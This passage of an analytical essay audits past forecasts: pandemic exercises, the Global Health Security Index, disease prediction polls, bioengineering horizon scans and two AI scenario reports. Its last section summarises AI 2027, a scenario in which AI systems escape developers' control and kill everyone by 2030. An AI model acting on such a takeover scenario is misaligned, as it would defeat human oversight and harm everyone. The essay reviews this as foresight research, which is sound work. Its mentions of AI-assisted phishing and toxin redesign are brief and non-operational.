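| Travel | Event 201: countries should work together to keep travel and trade going | Most countries restricted travel, and Australia and New Zealand closed their borders and had few deaths |
| Vaccine | Event 201: none would be available in the first year | Britain authorised one on 2 December 2020 |
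| Deaths | Event 201: 65 million worldwide in 18 months | The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 |

The exercises were best at identifying existing weaknesses, such as the lack of American mask factories and the unclear division of work between HHS and FEMA. They were worse at predicting how people would respond under pressure. Congress moved faster than HHS expected, the president used a power that officials had doubted he would use, and scientists made a vaccine sooner than was possible in the Event 201 scenario.

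Crimson Contagion seriously erred in leaving out early detection. It started on day 47, when the imaginary virus had already spread across the country and HHS had declared an emergency. In the real pandemic, day 47 fell on 7 March 2020, when the United States had confirmed only a few hundred cases. By then the country had lost weeks because the CDC's first test kits were faulty and federal rules held back tests from other laboratories. The choice of influenza also made the task easier, because the players had working antiviral drugs and a stockpiled vaccine that could serve as a first dose, neither of which was available for COVID-19.

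The exercises also largely left out politics, a gap HHS noticed, and it recommended that future exercises examine the political side of managing a pandemic. In Stateline's *How Misinformation, Federalism and Selfishness Hampered America's Virus Response*, public health experts call the real response undisciplined and ineffective. An official exercise probably could not have rehearsed a president contradicting his own health agencies, because the people in charge of it report to him.

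There is little sign that governments acted on the lessons of these exercises. HuffPost, relaying a *New York Times* investigation, reported that the Trump administration did little in response to Crimson Contagion. That is a weak test of whether exercises can change policy, because HHS finished the final report in January 2020 and had no time to seek the $10 billion emergency fund it recommended. Clade X is a fairer test, as its organisers published their recommendations some 20 months before the pandemic. They had asked for a plan to use all the country's hospitals in a catastrophe, but in 2019 HHS still found that some states had no plans for rationing care. The government did buy enough smallpox vaccine for every American after Dark Winter, but it did so after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, which would have been reason enough. Dark Winter's players were also unsure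 who was in charge, and Crimson Contagion's players had the same difficulty 18 years later, even though the problem was already known.

### Whether a match was bound to happen

When the Wuhan outbreak became news, some people asked whether Event 201 had predicted it. Its organisers replied in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that they had made no prediction and did not expect the new virus to kill 65 million people. One of them, Eric Toner, calls the exercises "primarily educational tools" in Contagion's *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*.

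A sceptic can go further and say that planners write so many scenarios that one will always resemble the next disaster. This is correct as far as the virus goes. The four scenarios used smallpox, an engineered virus, influenza and a coronavirus, which together cover most of the plausible causes of a pandemic. Coronaviruses had also caused two deadly new diseases since 2002, so choosing one for Event 201 was sensible but not daring.

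The objection is much weaker against the lessons. Crimson Contagion had the wrong virus, the wrong first city and a disease for which drugs already existed, yet its findings on supplies and authority held up better than anything in Event 201. Their success therefore cannot be due to a close match with COVID-19. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) dates from October 2019, before anyone knew of the virus, so hindsight does not explain it either. Hindsight may have influenced Event 201's recommendations, which the organisers published on 17 January 2020, when the new coronavirus was already in the news, though their videos of the October discussions can be used to check what the players said.

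A lesson from an exercise is in effect a conditional forecast, without a stated probability, that the response will fail at a particular point if a severe pandemic comes before anyone fixes the weakness. COVID-19 then met that condition, which seldom happens. Such a forecast deserves more credit the more easily it could have been wrong. Almost any large emergency brings shortages and confusion, so a warning of shortages alone deserves little credit. The finding that HHS could not legally give tasks to other departments was much more specific, and a single statute granting that power would have refuted it.

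Exercises cannot show how likely a pandemic is. A finance minister who read all four reports would have learned what to buy and which laws to change, but not whether to spend the money on preparing for a pandemic rather than for floods or a banking crisis. One real pandemic is only a single test of the lessons from these exercises, so it cannot show how often such lessons are right.

### The Global Health Security Index

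The Global Health Security Index, published in the same month as Event 201, gave a very different impression of the United States. The Johns Hopkins center compiled it with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, and the Economist Intelligence Unit. They used public information to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, their health systems, their compliance with international norms, and the political and social risks they faced. The average score was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5, the United Kingdom second with 77.9 and South Korea ninth with 70.2.

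The index had rated US emergency plans as good based on public documents, which can show that a plan exists but not whether it works. Two months earlier, HHS had tried using its own plans and found that they did not explain how the government would organise itself with HHS in the lead.

Both top-ranked countries went on to have more deaths per person than many countries ranked far below them. The GHS Index's compilers replied in *The U.S. and COVID-19*, in spring 2020, that first place had never meant "adequately prepared", and that the United States ranked 175th for access to healthcare and had scored zero for public confidence in government. According to the GHS Index's summary of a later article by the compilers, they acknowledged that they had not anticipated poor responses from high-scoring countries. Both replies are reasonable, but if low public trust can undo the benefits of good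 laboratories and large stockpiles, it should have lowered the United States' score by more than a few points.

Researchers soon tested the scores against deaths. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, found that the scores did not predict how the mostly wealthy members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development responded. The result can depend on the date, however. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher scores went with lower death rates, as one would expect if preparedness saved lives.

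The compilers' main defence is that raw death counts are misleading. Well-prepared countries count their dead more completely, and they tend to have older populations, which COVID-19 hits harder. In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (2023), Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, some of whom come from the organisations behind the index, tried to correct for both in 183 countries. To get around poor reporting, they used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number. To adjust for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at the American rate for their age. The correlation with the index was 0.11 before the age adjustment, which is close to zero, and −0.39 after it, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths for their age structure.

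This result is fragile. It depends on excess-death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. When Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the WHO or *The Economist* instead, the link disappeared. They argue that those two rely more heavily on reported deaths, which would bring back the original bias, but nobody can fully check any of the estimates in countries that do not register all deaths. Ledesma and colleagues also tested 57 measures, so they set a strict significance threshold of 0.0009. After they adjusted for national income, the overall index narrowly missed that threshold, with a p-value of 0.0015.

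Later studies partly support the compilers. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) found that, 300 days after the first case, reported death rates were slightly higher in countries with better scores. After corrections for missing data and age, a score ten points higher was associated with a death rate about 10% lower. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) found that, across 59 countries, higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021 but had little association with it from 2022 to 2024. The link was weak among countries at a similar level of development, so the index may partly measure wealth. New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC) reports a strong link for non-island countries and none for islands, several of which kept the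 virus out by closing their borders.

None of these corrections makes the top of the ranking match the outcomes. The United States, which the index ranked first, had the 41st lowest death ratio of 57 high-income countries on the age-adjusted measure of Ledesma and colleagues. Nuzzo and Ledesma (2023), in *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly*, write that nobody can completely explain this poor result without a full audit of the government's response. The index seems to roughly separate well-prepared from badly prepared countries worldwide, but it was a poor guide to which rich country would cope best.

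The same data offer a rare test of exercises, because one part of the index measures how well countries exercise their response plans. Countries that scored higher on this part had slightly fewer deaths for their age structure, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08 after adjustment for income). The uncertainty range includes both no benefit and a useful one. The score also does not measure whether countries fixed the faults their exercises exposed, which is how exercises would be expected to save lives.

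### The Johns Hopkins prediction polls

While the Johns Hopkins center was preparing Event 201, it was also running a project that, unlike the exercise, collected probability forecasts. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) describes 15 months of online forecasting from January 2019 to March 2020. The researchers worked with Hypermind, a French forecasting company, to recruit 562 volunteers, of whom 54% worked in public health and another 15% in other health fields. The volunteers made 10,750 forecasts on 61 questions about 19 diseases, such as how many cases an outbreak would reach by a given date. A typical question stayed open for about a month.

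The researchers combined only the most recent 30% of forecasts, using a formula much like the Good Judgment Project's. They then compared the combined forecasts with those of individual forecasters on the 54 questions open to everyone.

| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.465 |
| Average individual | 0.466 |
| Simple average of everyone | 0.331 |
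| Simple average of the most recent 30% | 0.276 |
| Full formula | 0.245 |

No individual beat the full formula. The average volunteer did no better than someone who gave every answer the same probability, even though most of the volunteers were health professionals. Individual errors evidently largely cancelled out, so the group's forecasts were far better than those of its typical member. The group was also well calibrated, and it did worse than equal probabilities on only six of the 61 questions. In an earlier project, a prediction market of medical professionals in Taiwan beat the historical average in 701 of 1,085 forecasts of influenza, dengue and enterovirus (Tung, Chou and Lin, 2015, *Using prediction markets of market scoring rule to forecast infectious diseases*).

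The polls do not show whether experts or generalists forecast disease better. Of the ten best forecasters, four worked in public health, three worked in other health fields and three were experienced Hypermind forecasters with no health background. The winner was both a public health professional and an experienced forecaster. Very few people were both, so the result is weak evidence of how many others could do as well.

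The last round, from January to March 2020, concentrated on COVID-19, with questions about how fast and how far it would spread. Sell and colleagues report that the group correctly forecast explosive growth, though with some uncertainty, which they attribute to poor testing and reporting. They do not give separate scores for these questions, so it is hard to tell how early or how confidently the group foresaw the pandemic. They also acknowledge that the highest answer options for several questions in the project were too low, which left forecasters no way to give a probability to outcomes the organisers had not anticipated.

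These forecasts also concerned a virus that doctors had already identified. Sell and colleagues found that few countries publish timely and reliable figures, which made it hard to write questions about newly emerging outbreaks. Such polls can therefore help a government judge how bad an outbreak will be a month later, but they depend on surveillance that is often missing when a new disease first appears.

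## Horizon scans of biological engineering

The volunteers in the Johns Hopkins polls could forecast only diseases that doctors had already identified. Horizon scans are done earlier, to identify which developments deserve attention. Two scans of biological engineering, which applies engineering methods to living things, are good test cases because their organisers described the procedure in detail and gave every entry a rough date.

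### How the IDEA protocol works

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate") is a recent relative of the Delphi method in which participants score privately before and after a discussion. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) describes the first scan, and *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) describes the second. The conservation scientist William Sutherland helped run both.

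In the 2017 scan, 27 participants from Britain and the United States asked colleagues for ideas and each submitted two to five issues. Broad issues tend to score higher than narrow ones, so the organisers circulated an example at five levels of detail. "Dual-use research" was too broad and a single symposium on one type of experiment was too narrow. The right level was something like the changing regulation of "gain-of-function" experiments, which give an organism new abilities. Merging duplicates left 70 issues.

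Participants scored all 70 issues privately, and the organisers kept about half. Any participant could rescue an issue that was about to be dropped, and they saved two this way. Two or three people, generally not experts in the topic, then investigated each of the 34 remaining issues. The group met in Cambridge in November 2016, discussed the issues one by one, and scored them again privately. The organisers combined the second scores and took the top 20, but merged one issue into another and replaced "brain–machine interfaces", which participants thought was outside the subject, with a slightly lower-scoring issue.

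The 2020 scan had 38 participants from six continents, half of whom had taken part in the 2017 scan. They produced 83 issues, which two rounds of scoring cut to 41 and then 20. Only 25 participants could attend the workshop in October 2019. The organisers asked whoever had proposed an issue to keep quiet until at least three others had spoken, and they assigned at least two "cynics" to research each issue beforehand.

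The scan's organizers also secretly asked two participants to act as devil's advocates and propose more speculative issues. The two proposed nine, of which six reached the shortlist and four the final 20. Two average participants would together have supplied about one of the final 20. This is an encouraging result for a simple change, but two people are too few to show whether the role or their own imagination made the difference.

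Many participants changed their rankings after discussion. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation was effective, but only later events could show whether the new rankings were more accurate.

### The score out of 1,000

Participants gave each issue one "suitability" score of up to 1,000, reflecting its likelihood, novelty and impact on society. They also marked whether they had heard of the issue before. Some people score more generously than others, so the organisers converted each score into a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below that person's average. If one participant's scores average 500 with a standard deviation of 200, and another's average 700 with a standard deviation of 50, an 800 from the first and a 775 from the second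 both become 1.5. The organisers then averaged the z-scores for each issue.

The method is fair to harsh and generous scorers, but its scores don't show how probable the scorers thought each issue was, which a later auditor would most want to know. An issue can earn 600 because it is nearly certain and moderately important, or because it is improbable and catastrophic. Without a probability, nobody can calculate a Brier score. Kemp and colleagues considered asking for three separate scores and a measure of uncertainty. They decided against it because it would burden participants for little gain, experts judge their own uncertainty badly, and they wanted to keep the results comparable with those from 2017.

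Participants also agreed less than a list of 20 suggests. Wintle and colleagues measured first-round agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and got 0.150. The typical correlation between two participants' rankings was 0.11. The researchers call the agreement substantial and highly significant. It was greater than chance would produce, but 0.150 is low, and a different panel could easily have chosen a different list.

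A partly different panel repeated the scan in 2020. Kemp and colleagues say the two lists differ substantially, and they suggest this is because the 2020 scan used a broader definition of the field, included new participants and followed three years of new research. The broader definition cannot explain much, since by their account only two of the 20 issues on the 2020 list would have fallen outside the earlier definition.

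On average, 69% of participants in the 2020 scan had already heard of an issue on the final list, compared with 71% for the shortlist. The scans were therefore mostly a way for specialists to tell outsiders what specialists already knew, which is useful but different from spotting developments nobody has noticed.

### The security issues and what followed

About half of the entries in the 2017 scan concern security or misuse, and fewer do in the 2020 scan. Both panels sorted their issues into time bands of under five years, five to ten years, and more than ten years. Counting from the workshops, the shortest band ended in late 2021 for the 2017 scan and in late 2024 for the 2020 scan.

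| Issue | Scan and time band | Events up to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome editing | 2017, under 5 years | He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in November 2018 |
| Gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population | 2017, under 5 years | Laboratory work advanced, with no publicly known release into the wild |
| Military funding of biological engineering | 2017, under 5 years | Funding stayed high, and in 2018 critics warned that others might see a US project to spread plant viruses by insect as weapons research |
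| Illegal drugs from engineered microbes | 2017, 5–10 years | No publicly known criminal production on any scale; fentanyl, which needs no microbes, took over the US opioid market |
| Corporate espionage and biocrime | 2017, 5–10 years | In 2020 Britain, the United States and Canada accused Russian hackers of targeting COVID-19 vaccine research |
| Tampering with DNA data or automated laboratories | 2017, 5–10 years | Researchers demonstrated it, but no harmful organism is known to have resulted |
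| Lists of dangerous species becoming outdated | 2017, over 10 years | A 2024 US framework asked DNA suppliers to plan for screening by harmful function as well as by listed organism |
| "Cloud labs" that run experiments for remote customers | 2020, under 5 years | They became more capable, with no publicly known attack that used one |
| Design of proteins for a chosen function | 2020, under 5 years | AI made it far easier, and in 2025 researchers showed that redesigned toxins could slip past DNA suppliers' checks |
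| State and police use of DNA databases | 2020, under 5 years | Police use continued, and in 2023 hackers obtained data on 6.9 million customers of the testing company 23andMe |
| Chemicals that act on the brain as weapons | 2020, over 10 years | In 2021 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention decided that police use of such chemicals as aerosols breached the treaty's purpose |

The panels predicted the technology's capabilities well. Genome editing, protein design and cloud labs all advanced within the expected time or close to it. The panels predicted harm less well, because few of the feared misuses have happened. The table also overstates their foresight, since several threats already existed when they listed them. Wintle and colleagues illustrate corporate espionage with a man who had already pleaded guilty to trying to steal trade secrets from seed companies, and Kemp and colleagues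 illustrate the misuse of DNA databases with China's collection of blood samples from Uighurs.

The time bands are also hard to check against what happened. Wintle and colleagues call an issue's relevance a "subjective and fuzzy measure" that could mean the issue is under way, established or at a tipping point by the given year. By that definition, gene drives were relevant by 2021 because governments and scientists were arguing about them, though nobody had released one.

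### Vaccine platforms and artificial intelligence

Participants in the 2017 scan identified an important technology but got its date wrong. They listed "platform technologies to address emerging disease pandemics", meaning reusable systems that scientists can quickly adapt to a new germ, and placed them more than ten years away, which meant after November 2026. Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, four years after the workshop. It used messenger RNA, a platform that developers can adapt to a new target by changing the genetic sequence.

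Wintle and colleagues do not mention messenger RNA in that entry, which gives antibodies grown in plants and standard components for influenza vaccines as its examples. The American company Moderna had already begun testing a messenger RNA influenza vaccine in people before the workshop, so the panel could have known about the technology. The panel put vaccines grown in plants in the nearer band of five to ten years. Canada did authorise a plant-grown COVID-19 vaccine in 2022, but its maker closed the following year. The panel's date was therefore right for plant-grown vaccines but wrong for messenger RNA vaccines, which mattered more.

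In the panel's favour, the pandemic brought money and urgency at a time nobody could have predicted, and without it these vaccines might well have taken until the late 2020s. The bands also partly reflected how directly an issue would affect society, and Wintle and colleagues put platforms in the last band because they expected platforms to have an indirect influence. But an issue on a list about pandemics should be dated with the possibility of a pandemic in mind. Looking back in 2020, Kemp and colleagues wrote that the entry had taken on "particular significance" and reprinted the 2017 list with the entry still in the band for more than ten years.

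Both panels foresaw part of what AI would do for biology. The 2017 panel expected automated tools in five to ten years, with AI software designing and analysing experiments and so reducing the specialist skill required. Its entry on these tools describes them as an opportunity for countries with little biotechnology and does not discuss misuse. The 2020 panel expected machine learning to transform protein design within five years. It came closer to later concerns about AI by warning that people could use the results to make agents more lethal or toxins easier to produce. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved protein structure prediction thirteen months after the 2020 panel's workshop.

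Neither list includes a general-purpose AI system that could advise a novice on laboratory work, though governments and AI companies were treating such systems as a serious risk within four years of the second workshop. The 2020 panel was considering specialized tools for experts. The omission is understandable because the language models of 2019 could not have given much help, but horizon scans are meant to identify this kind of development.

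### The World Health Organization's scans and later ones

WHO ran a scan of dual-use concerns in 2021. Its report had the same lead author as the 2020 scan, Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), so the two are not fully independent. According to CSER, experts from a range of disciplines looked at developments that could cause concern over the next two decades and chose 15 priorities. They used the IDEA protocol again.

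*Dual-use research of concern guidelines* (Sett, 2024), written for a network of virus collections, summarises some of the priorities. For the next five years, the panel was concerned about cloud laboratories and synthetic genomics, which make dangerous capabilities available without physical access to a laboratory or a sample. It was also concerned about research on diseases such as COVID-19 that might reveal how a virus evades immunity. For about ten years ahead, it listed deep learning and other computational methods that might not need laboratory work. Other priorities were about governance, such as the lack of a global framework for dual-use research and the need to consider safety when designing a project.

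The panel's date for deep learning already looks too late. In 2025 researchers in California used an AI model trained on genomes to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Harvard's Belfer Center calls viral design a near-term concern because viral genomes are short and comparatively easy to make. It adds that the need for laboratories, trained staff and testing still hinders misuse, though these obstacles are weakening. The panel was therefore wrong more about the pace of the software than about the threat as a whole.

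The entry on governance has proved more accurate, though it described a gap that already existed. WHO published a framework in 2022, but two years later Sett found little or no international consensus on how to handle dual-use research. Publishers and journal editors were still comparing their separate practices at a September 2025 meeting described in WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*.

A separate scan of global health shows how the protocol can filter out the novel issues a scan is meant to find. For WHO's *Emerging trends and technologies* (2022), 29 experts proposed 68 issues, which the organisers merged into 58. The experts cut these to 27 and then 15, after a two-week online discussion in February 2021 in which only 16 of them took part. No issue that fewer than 60% of participants had heard of reached the shortlist, which the organisers acknowledge as a systematic bias against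 novelty. The panel's scores agreed most closely on issues connected with the pandemic then under way, such as vaccine distribution and telemedicine, which suggests that current events influenced the panel's view of the next twenty years.

Scans by other bodies define dual use differently or use looser methods. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre looked for civilian research with military uses and military research with civilian uses. It found 14 issues and discussed seven, four of which involved biology, including gene editing and human enhancement. The Stimson Center's *A Critical Juncture*, a preliminary scan from 2025, surveys how four technologies, including AI, affect the control of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reviews current applications and trends, so it contains little that could later be judged right or wrong. Kemp and colleagues had planned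 to repeat the bioengineering scan every three years, but no third edition seems to have followed.

### Audits of similar forecasts

Nobody appears to have audited the bioengineering scans in full. When the 2020 paper was under review, a referee asked whether any of the 2017 issues had come into effect. Kemp and colleagues replied that a comprehensive answer would need a separate method and article. They described progress on four of the 20, namely genome editing, military funding, photosynthesis and vaccine platforms. All four had advanced, but a selection of successes cannot give a hit rate. (They also date the gene-edited twins to late 2019, a year too late.)

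Conservation scientists have checked their own first scan more thoroughly. *Ten Years On* (Sutherland et al., 2019) reviewed all 15 issues from a 2009 global scan. Five had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution and laboratory-grown meat. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged. Thus 11 of the 15 (73%) had at least moderate effects. Kemp and colleagues cite a similar figure for a long-running Delphi study of health care, whose participants were right on 14 of 18 issues (78%).

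These results are good, and better than a sceptic might expect over a decade, but Sutherland led both the conservation scan and its review, and what counts as "moderate effects" depends heavily on the reviewer's judgment. Most of the conservation issues were also gradual trends. A deliberate attack depends on the decisions of a few people, and a panel can judge every trend correctly without learning anything about those decisions.

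Kott and Perconti (2018) tested much longer-range forecasts, made in the 1990s, about the military technology of 2020. Expert assessors judged these quite accurate overall. Forecasts about collecting and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about technologies with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles. Biological engineering falls between the two, since its designs are information but someone still has to make and test the organism.

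A broader study by Fye and colleagues (2013) compared technology forecasts on nine attributes, such as their method, subject and source. Only the method and the time span significantly affected accuracy. Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate than longer-term ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones such as expert opinion. However, expert forecasts had the largest share of predicted events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that expert opinion is best for predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

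The vaccine platforms fit this pattern, as the panel named the right technology but gave it the wrong date. The pattern also suggests taking a scan's list more seriously than its time bands. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the time required about as often as they underestimated it, so the two late dates for vaccine platforms and deep learning do not establish that biology panels generally set their dates too late. Dates that are too late are also the first errors anyone can see. If other long-range entries turn out to be decades away, nobody will know until the 2030s or later.

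### Missed threats and false alarms

A panel can raise a false alarm by listing a threat that never matters, or it can miss a threat that does. False alarms are much easier to count because the list is finite. An auditor can judge each of the 20 entries and report a percentage, as the conservation reviewers did. Some judgments will be arguable, because a warning may have prevented the harm or the threat may still emerge, but it is clear which entries need judging.

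No such list exists of the things a panel left out. The auditor has to decide which later events were important enough, whether they fell within the subject, and whether a broad entry already covered them. It is unclear, for instance, whether "automated tools for biological design" should count as foreseeing an AI chatbot that explains laboratory methods. For the same panel, one careful auditor could count one missed threat and another could count ten. Calculating the percentage of threats missed would also require the total number the panel could have listed, which nobody knows.

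Published hit rates reflect a scan's false alarms but not the threats it missed, so panels can improve them by choosing safe entries. A panel that listed only familiar trends would raise almost no false alarms and miss every surprise. The WHO health scan's bias against little-known issues pushes in that direction. For dangerous technology, however, a missed threat usually does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose that following up an entry costs $1 million and that early warning of one real threat would save $100 million. Following up a list of 20 entries with 19 false alarms would then cost $20 million and save $100 million, provided that somebody acted on the one good warning.

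The organisers explained some of their omissions. Wintle and colleagues left out the extreme danger from small groups with malicious intent because specialists already discussed it widely, so the absence of bioterrorism from the list does not show that the panel overlooked it. They also say that readers should not treat the 20 entries as the 20 greatest risks.

Wintle and colleagues also excluded some issues as too improbable or far off, such as xenobiology, the attempt to build life with a chemistry unlike that of natural organisms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that "mirror" bacteria, made from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They thought such an organism was at least ten years away and urged others not to make one. An audit based on events would not count the exclusion of xenobiology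 as a miss, because no harm has followed. But early warnings are meant for far-off dangers that scientists can still decide to avoid, and Wintle and colleagues conceded that the issues they had rejected as too remote can make good entries because they are remote.

The 2020 organisers made this kind of check easier by publishing the participants' anonymous scores for all 83 proposals. An auditor can tell whether the group voted down a threat or nobody thought of it, and so whether the organisers need to change the scoring or invite different people.

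### Whether a scan should predict at all

Like the National Academies' advisers, scan organisers often reject hit rates as a measure of success and say that a scan is meant to direct attention. WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) describes foresight as "not a predictive or forecasting tool" but a way to show a range of options and reduce blind spots. The organisers of the WHO health scan likewise say they did not aim to predict events.

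The defence is partly right. Wintle and colleagues report that a scan of Antarctic research informed logistics and technology plans that national programmes then used to guide spending. Britain's Natural Environment Research Council also drew on the yearly conservation scans in its strategy. There is less evidence for biological engineering. WHO's 2022 framework cites its own dual-use scan and recommends similar exercises, but this doesn't show that any government changed a policy because of the scan.

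Organisers do not use the defence consistently, though. Kemp and colleagues justify their method partly by its accuracy, citing the 14 correct issues out of 18 and studies in which the IDEA protocol outperformed prediction markets. Those studies used questions with checkable answers, but a suitability score out of 1,000 has no correct answer. Publicity can also raise expectations. A 2021 news release about the 2020 scan was titled *Experts 'scan horizon' to help prepare governments for next major biosecurity threat*, and a minister who read it could reasonably think that the experts expected the listed threats to occur.

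Directing attention also requires some prediction. Budgets and officials' time are limited, so a panel that recommends an issue implicitly judges it more likely or more harmful than the issues it rejects. The panel also makes a prediction when it assigns an issue to a time band. A funder who believed the 2017 panel's date for pandemic vaccine platforms would have had good reason to spend money on something else first.

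## Two scenario reports on AI: 2018 and 2025

The bioengineering panels gave each development a short entry with a time band, while two groups worried about AI wrote scenarios. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, described how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI within five years, without giving more specific dates. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave an almost month-by-month account of AI overtaking human ability. Enough time has passed to check all of the first report and the opening of the second.

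### The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence

In February 2017 Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of CSER in Cambridge held a two-day workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Specialists in cybersecurity, AI and robotics gave talks, and the participants discussed threats and then defences. The next day a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and feasible. A year later Brundage, Avin and colleagues published the results in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The report had 26 authors, from universities, think tanks, a security company and the AI company OpenAI, among others.

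"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) covered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or seemed plausible within five years, so its horizon ended in early 2023. It left out accidents, unemployment and races between rival developers.

Brundage and colleagues mainly argued that AI could reduce the labour cost of attacks. An attacker normally has to choose between reaching many people with a crude attack and reaching a few with a good one. In phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, a generic email costs almost nothing but rarely works. "Spear phishing" works better, but someone has to research the victim and write a convincing message. If AI did this work, more attackers could afford spear phishing and could use it on far more people. Brundage and colleagues also expected attacks to become harder to trace and to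 exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

Brundage and colleagues divided the threats into digital, physical and political security and illustrated each with short stories. In one, software analyses the online profile of a woman who manages a security robot, and she receives a malware-infected brochure about model trains. In another, a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb enters a ministry, recognises the finance minister and explodes. In a third, police detain a man because a prediction system has flagged his angry posts and his purchase of smoke bombs. The researchers warned that these were not "definitive forecasts", that some might prove impossible within five years, and that others were already happening on a small scale. A scenario that never came true therefore doesn't prove them wrong, but comparing the scenarios with later events does show where their reasoning was good.

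| Scenario | Closest events up to 2026 | Timing against the five-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation by synthetic voice or video | In 2019 a cloned voice persuaded the head of a British energy firm to transfer €220,000; in 2024 a faked video call cost the engineering company Arup about $25 million | On time |
| Faked videos of political leaders | In March 2022 a fake President Zelensky told Ukrainians to surrender | On time, with little effect |
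| Automated surveillance of dissent | Police in Xinjiang, China, were already detaining people whom a data system had flagged | Already happening |
| Tailored phishing at scale | Public chatbots made it cheap from late 2022 | At the very end |
| Attacks with commercial drones | Explosive drones went off near President Maduro of Venezuela in August 2018 | On time, but with little AI |
| Automated discovery of software flaws | An AI model found thousands of serious flaws in 2026 | About three years late |
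| Robot assassins and swarms of thousands of drones | No publicly known terrorist case | Not so far |

Synthetic media came closest to what the group had described. While they were writing, "deepfakes", videos with one person's face swapped onto another's body, were spreading on Reddit, and they saw this as an early sign that people would stop trusting video. They discussed this mainly as a threat to politics, but private individuals bore much of the harm. The company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, 96% of them pornographic.

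The only dated probability in the phishing discussion came from a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, where 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within twelve months. Brundage and colleagues knew of no documented case when they published. The first widely reported frauds using cloned voices came after the twelve months had passed, and tailored text came later. But the group's reasoning held up well once the tools existed. They had suggested, for instance, that attackers might no longer need to speak their victims' language. In a small 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, 54% of recipients clicked a link in messages that AI had researched and written, the same rate as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for generic spam.

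Brundage and colleagues were right about drones as a weapon but mostly wrong about the role of AI. Islamic State had already dropped explosives from hobby drones before 2018, and later non-state attackers largely kept human pilots. Both armies in Ukraine now use huge numbers of drones, some of which can steer themselves over the last stretch, but the group had worried more about terrorists and lone attackers. The group did say that the drone threat existed independently of AI, so their physical scenarios are the weakest evidence of foresight about AI itself.

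Automated discovery of software flaws came late, and on a larger scale than in the 2018 report's story, in which a criminal gang uses neural networks to find dozens of flaws and holds tens of millions of people's devices to ransom. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports that the AI company Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to a model that had found thousands of flaws, so that they could use it for defence.

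### What the 2018 group did not foresee

The 2018 report's biggest omission was the public, general-purpose language model. Brundage and colleagues pictured attackers assembling separate, specialised tools for writing messages, recognising faces and testing software. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, three months before their horizon ended, and put a good part of this into one product that anyone could use by typing a request. The group expected text generation to improve, but not that the same system would also write code and answer questions on almost any subject. Like the bioengineering panels, they did not consider a chatbot that helps a novice with laboratory work.

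The change also affected who could prevent misuse. The group saw open sharing of code as the main difficulty and raised the idea of "central access", in which a company lets customers use a system without handing it over. Their examples were modest, such as image recognition, but companies later sold access to most of the strongest language models this way. This let Microsoft and OpenAI close the accounts of state-backed hackers who had been using the models in 2024.

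The group also suggested assessing the risks of some research before publishing it. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later. Three of the report's authors had listed OpenAI as their employer, so the report may well have influenced the decision to hold the model back, though OpenAI's staff could have reached the same view without it.

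### AI 2027: a story with dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its AI agents are clumsy assistants in mid-2025 and replace its best programmers in March 2027. They then speed up AI research so much that superhuman systems exist by the end of that year. This feedback, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate, is usually called an intelligence explosion. In one ending, developers slow down and keep control, and in the other they race ahead and the AI kills everyone by 2030.

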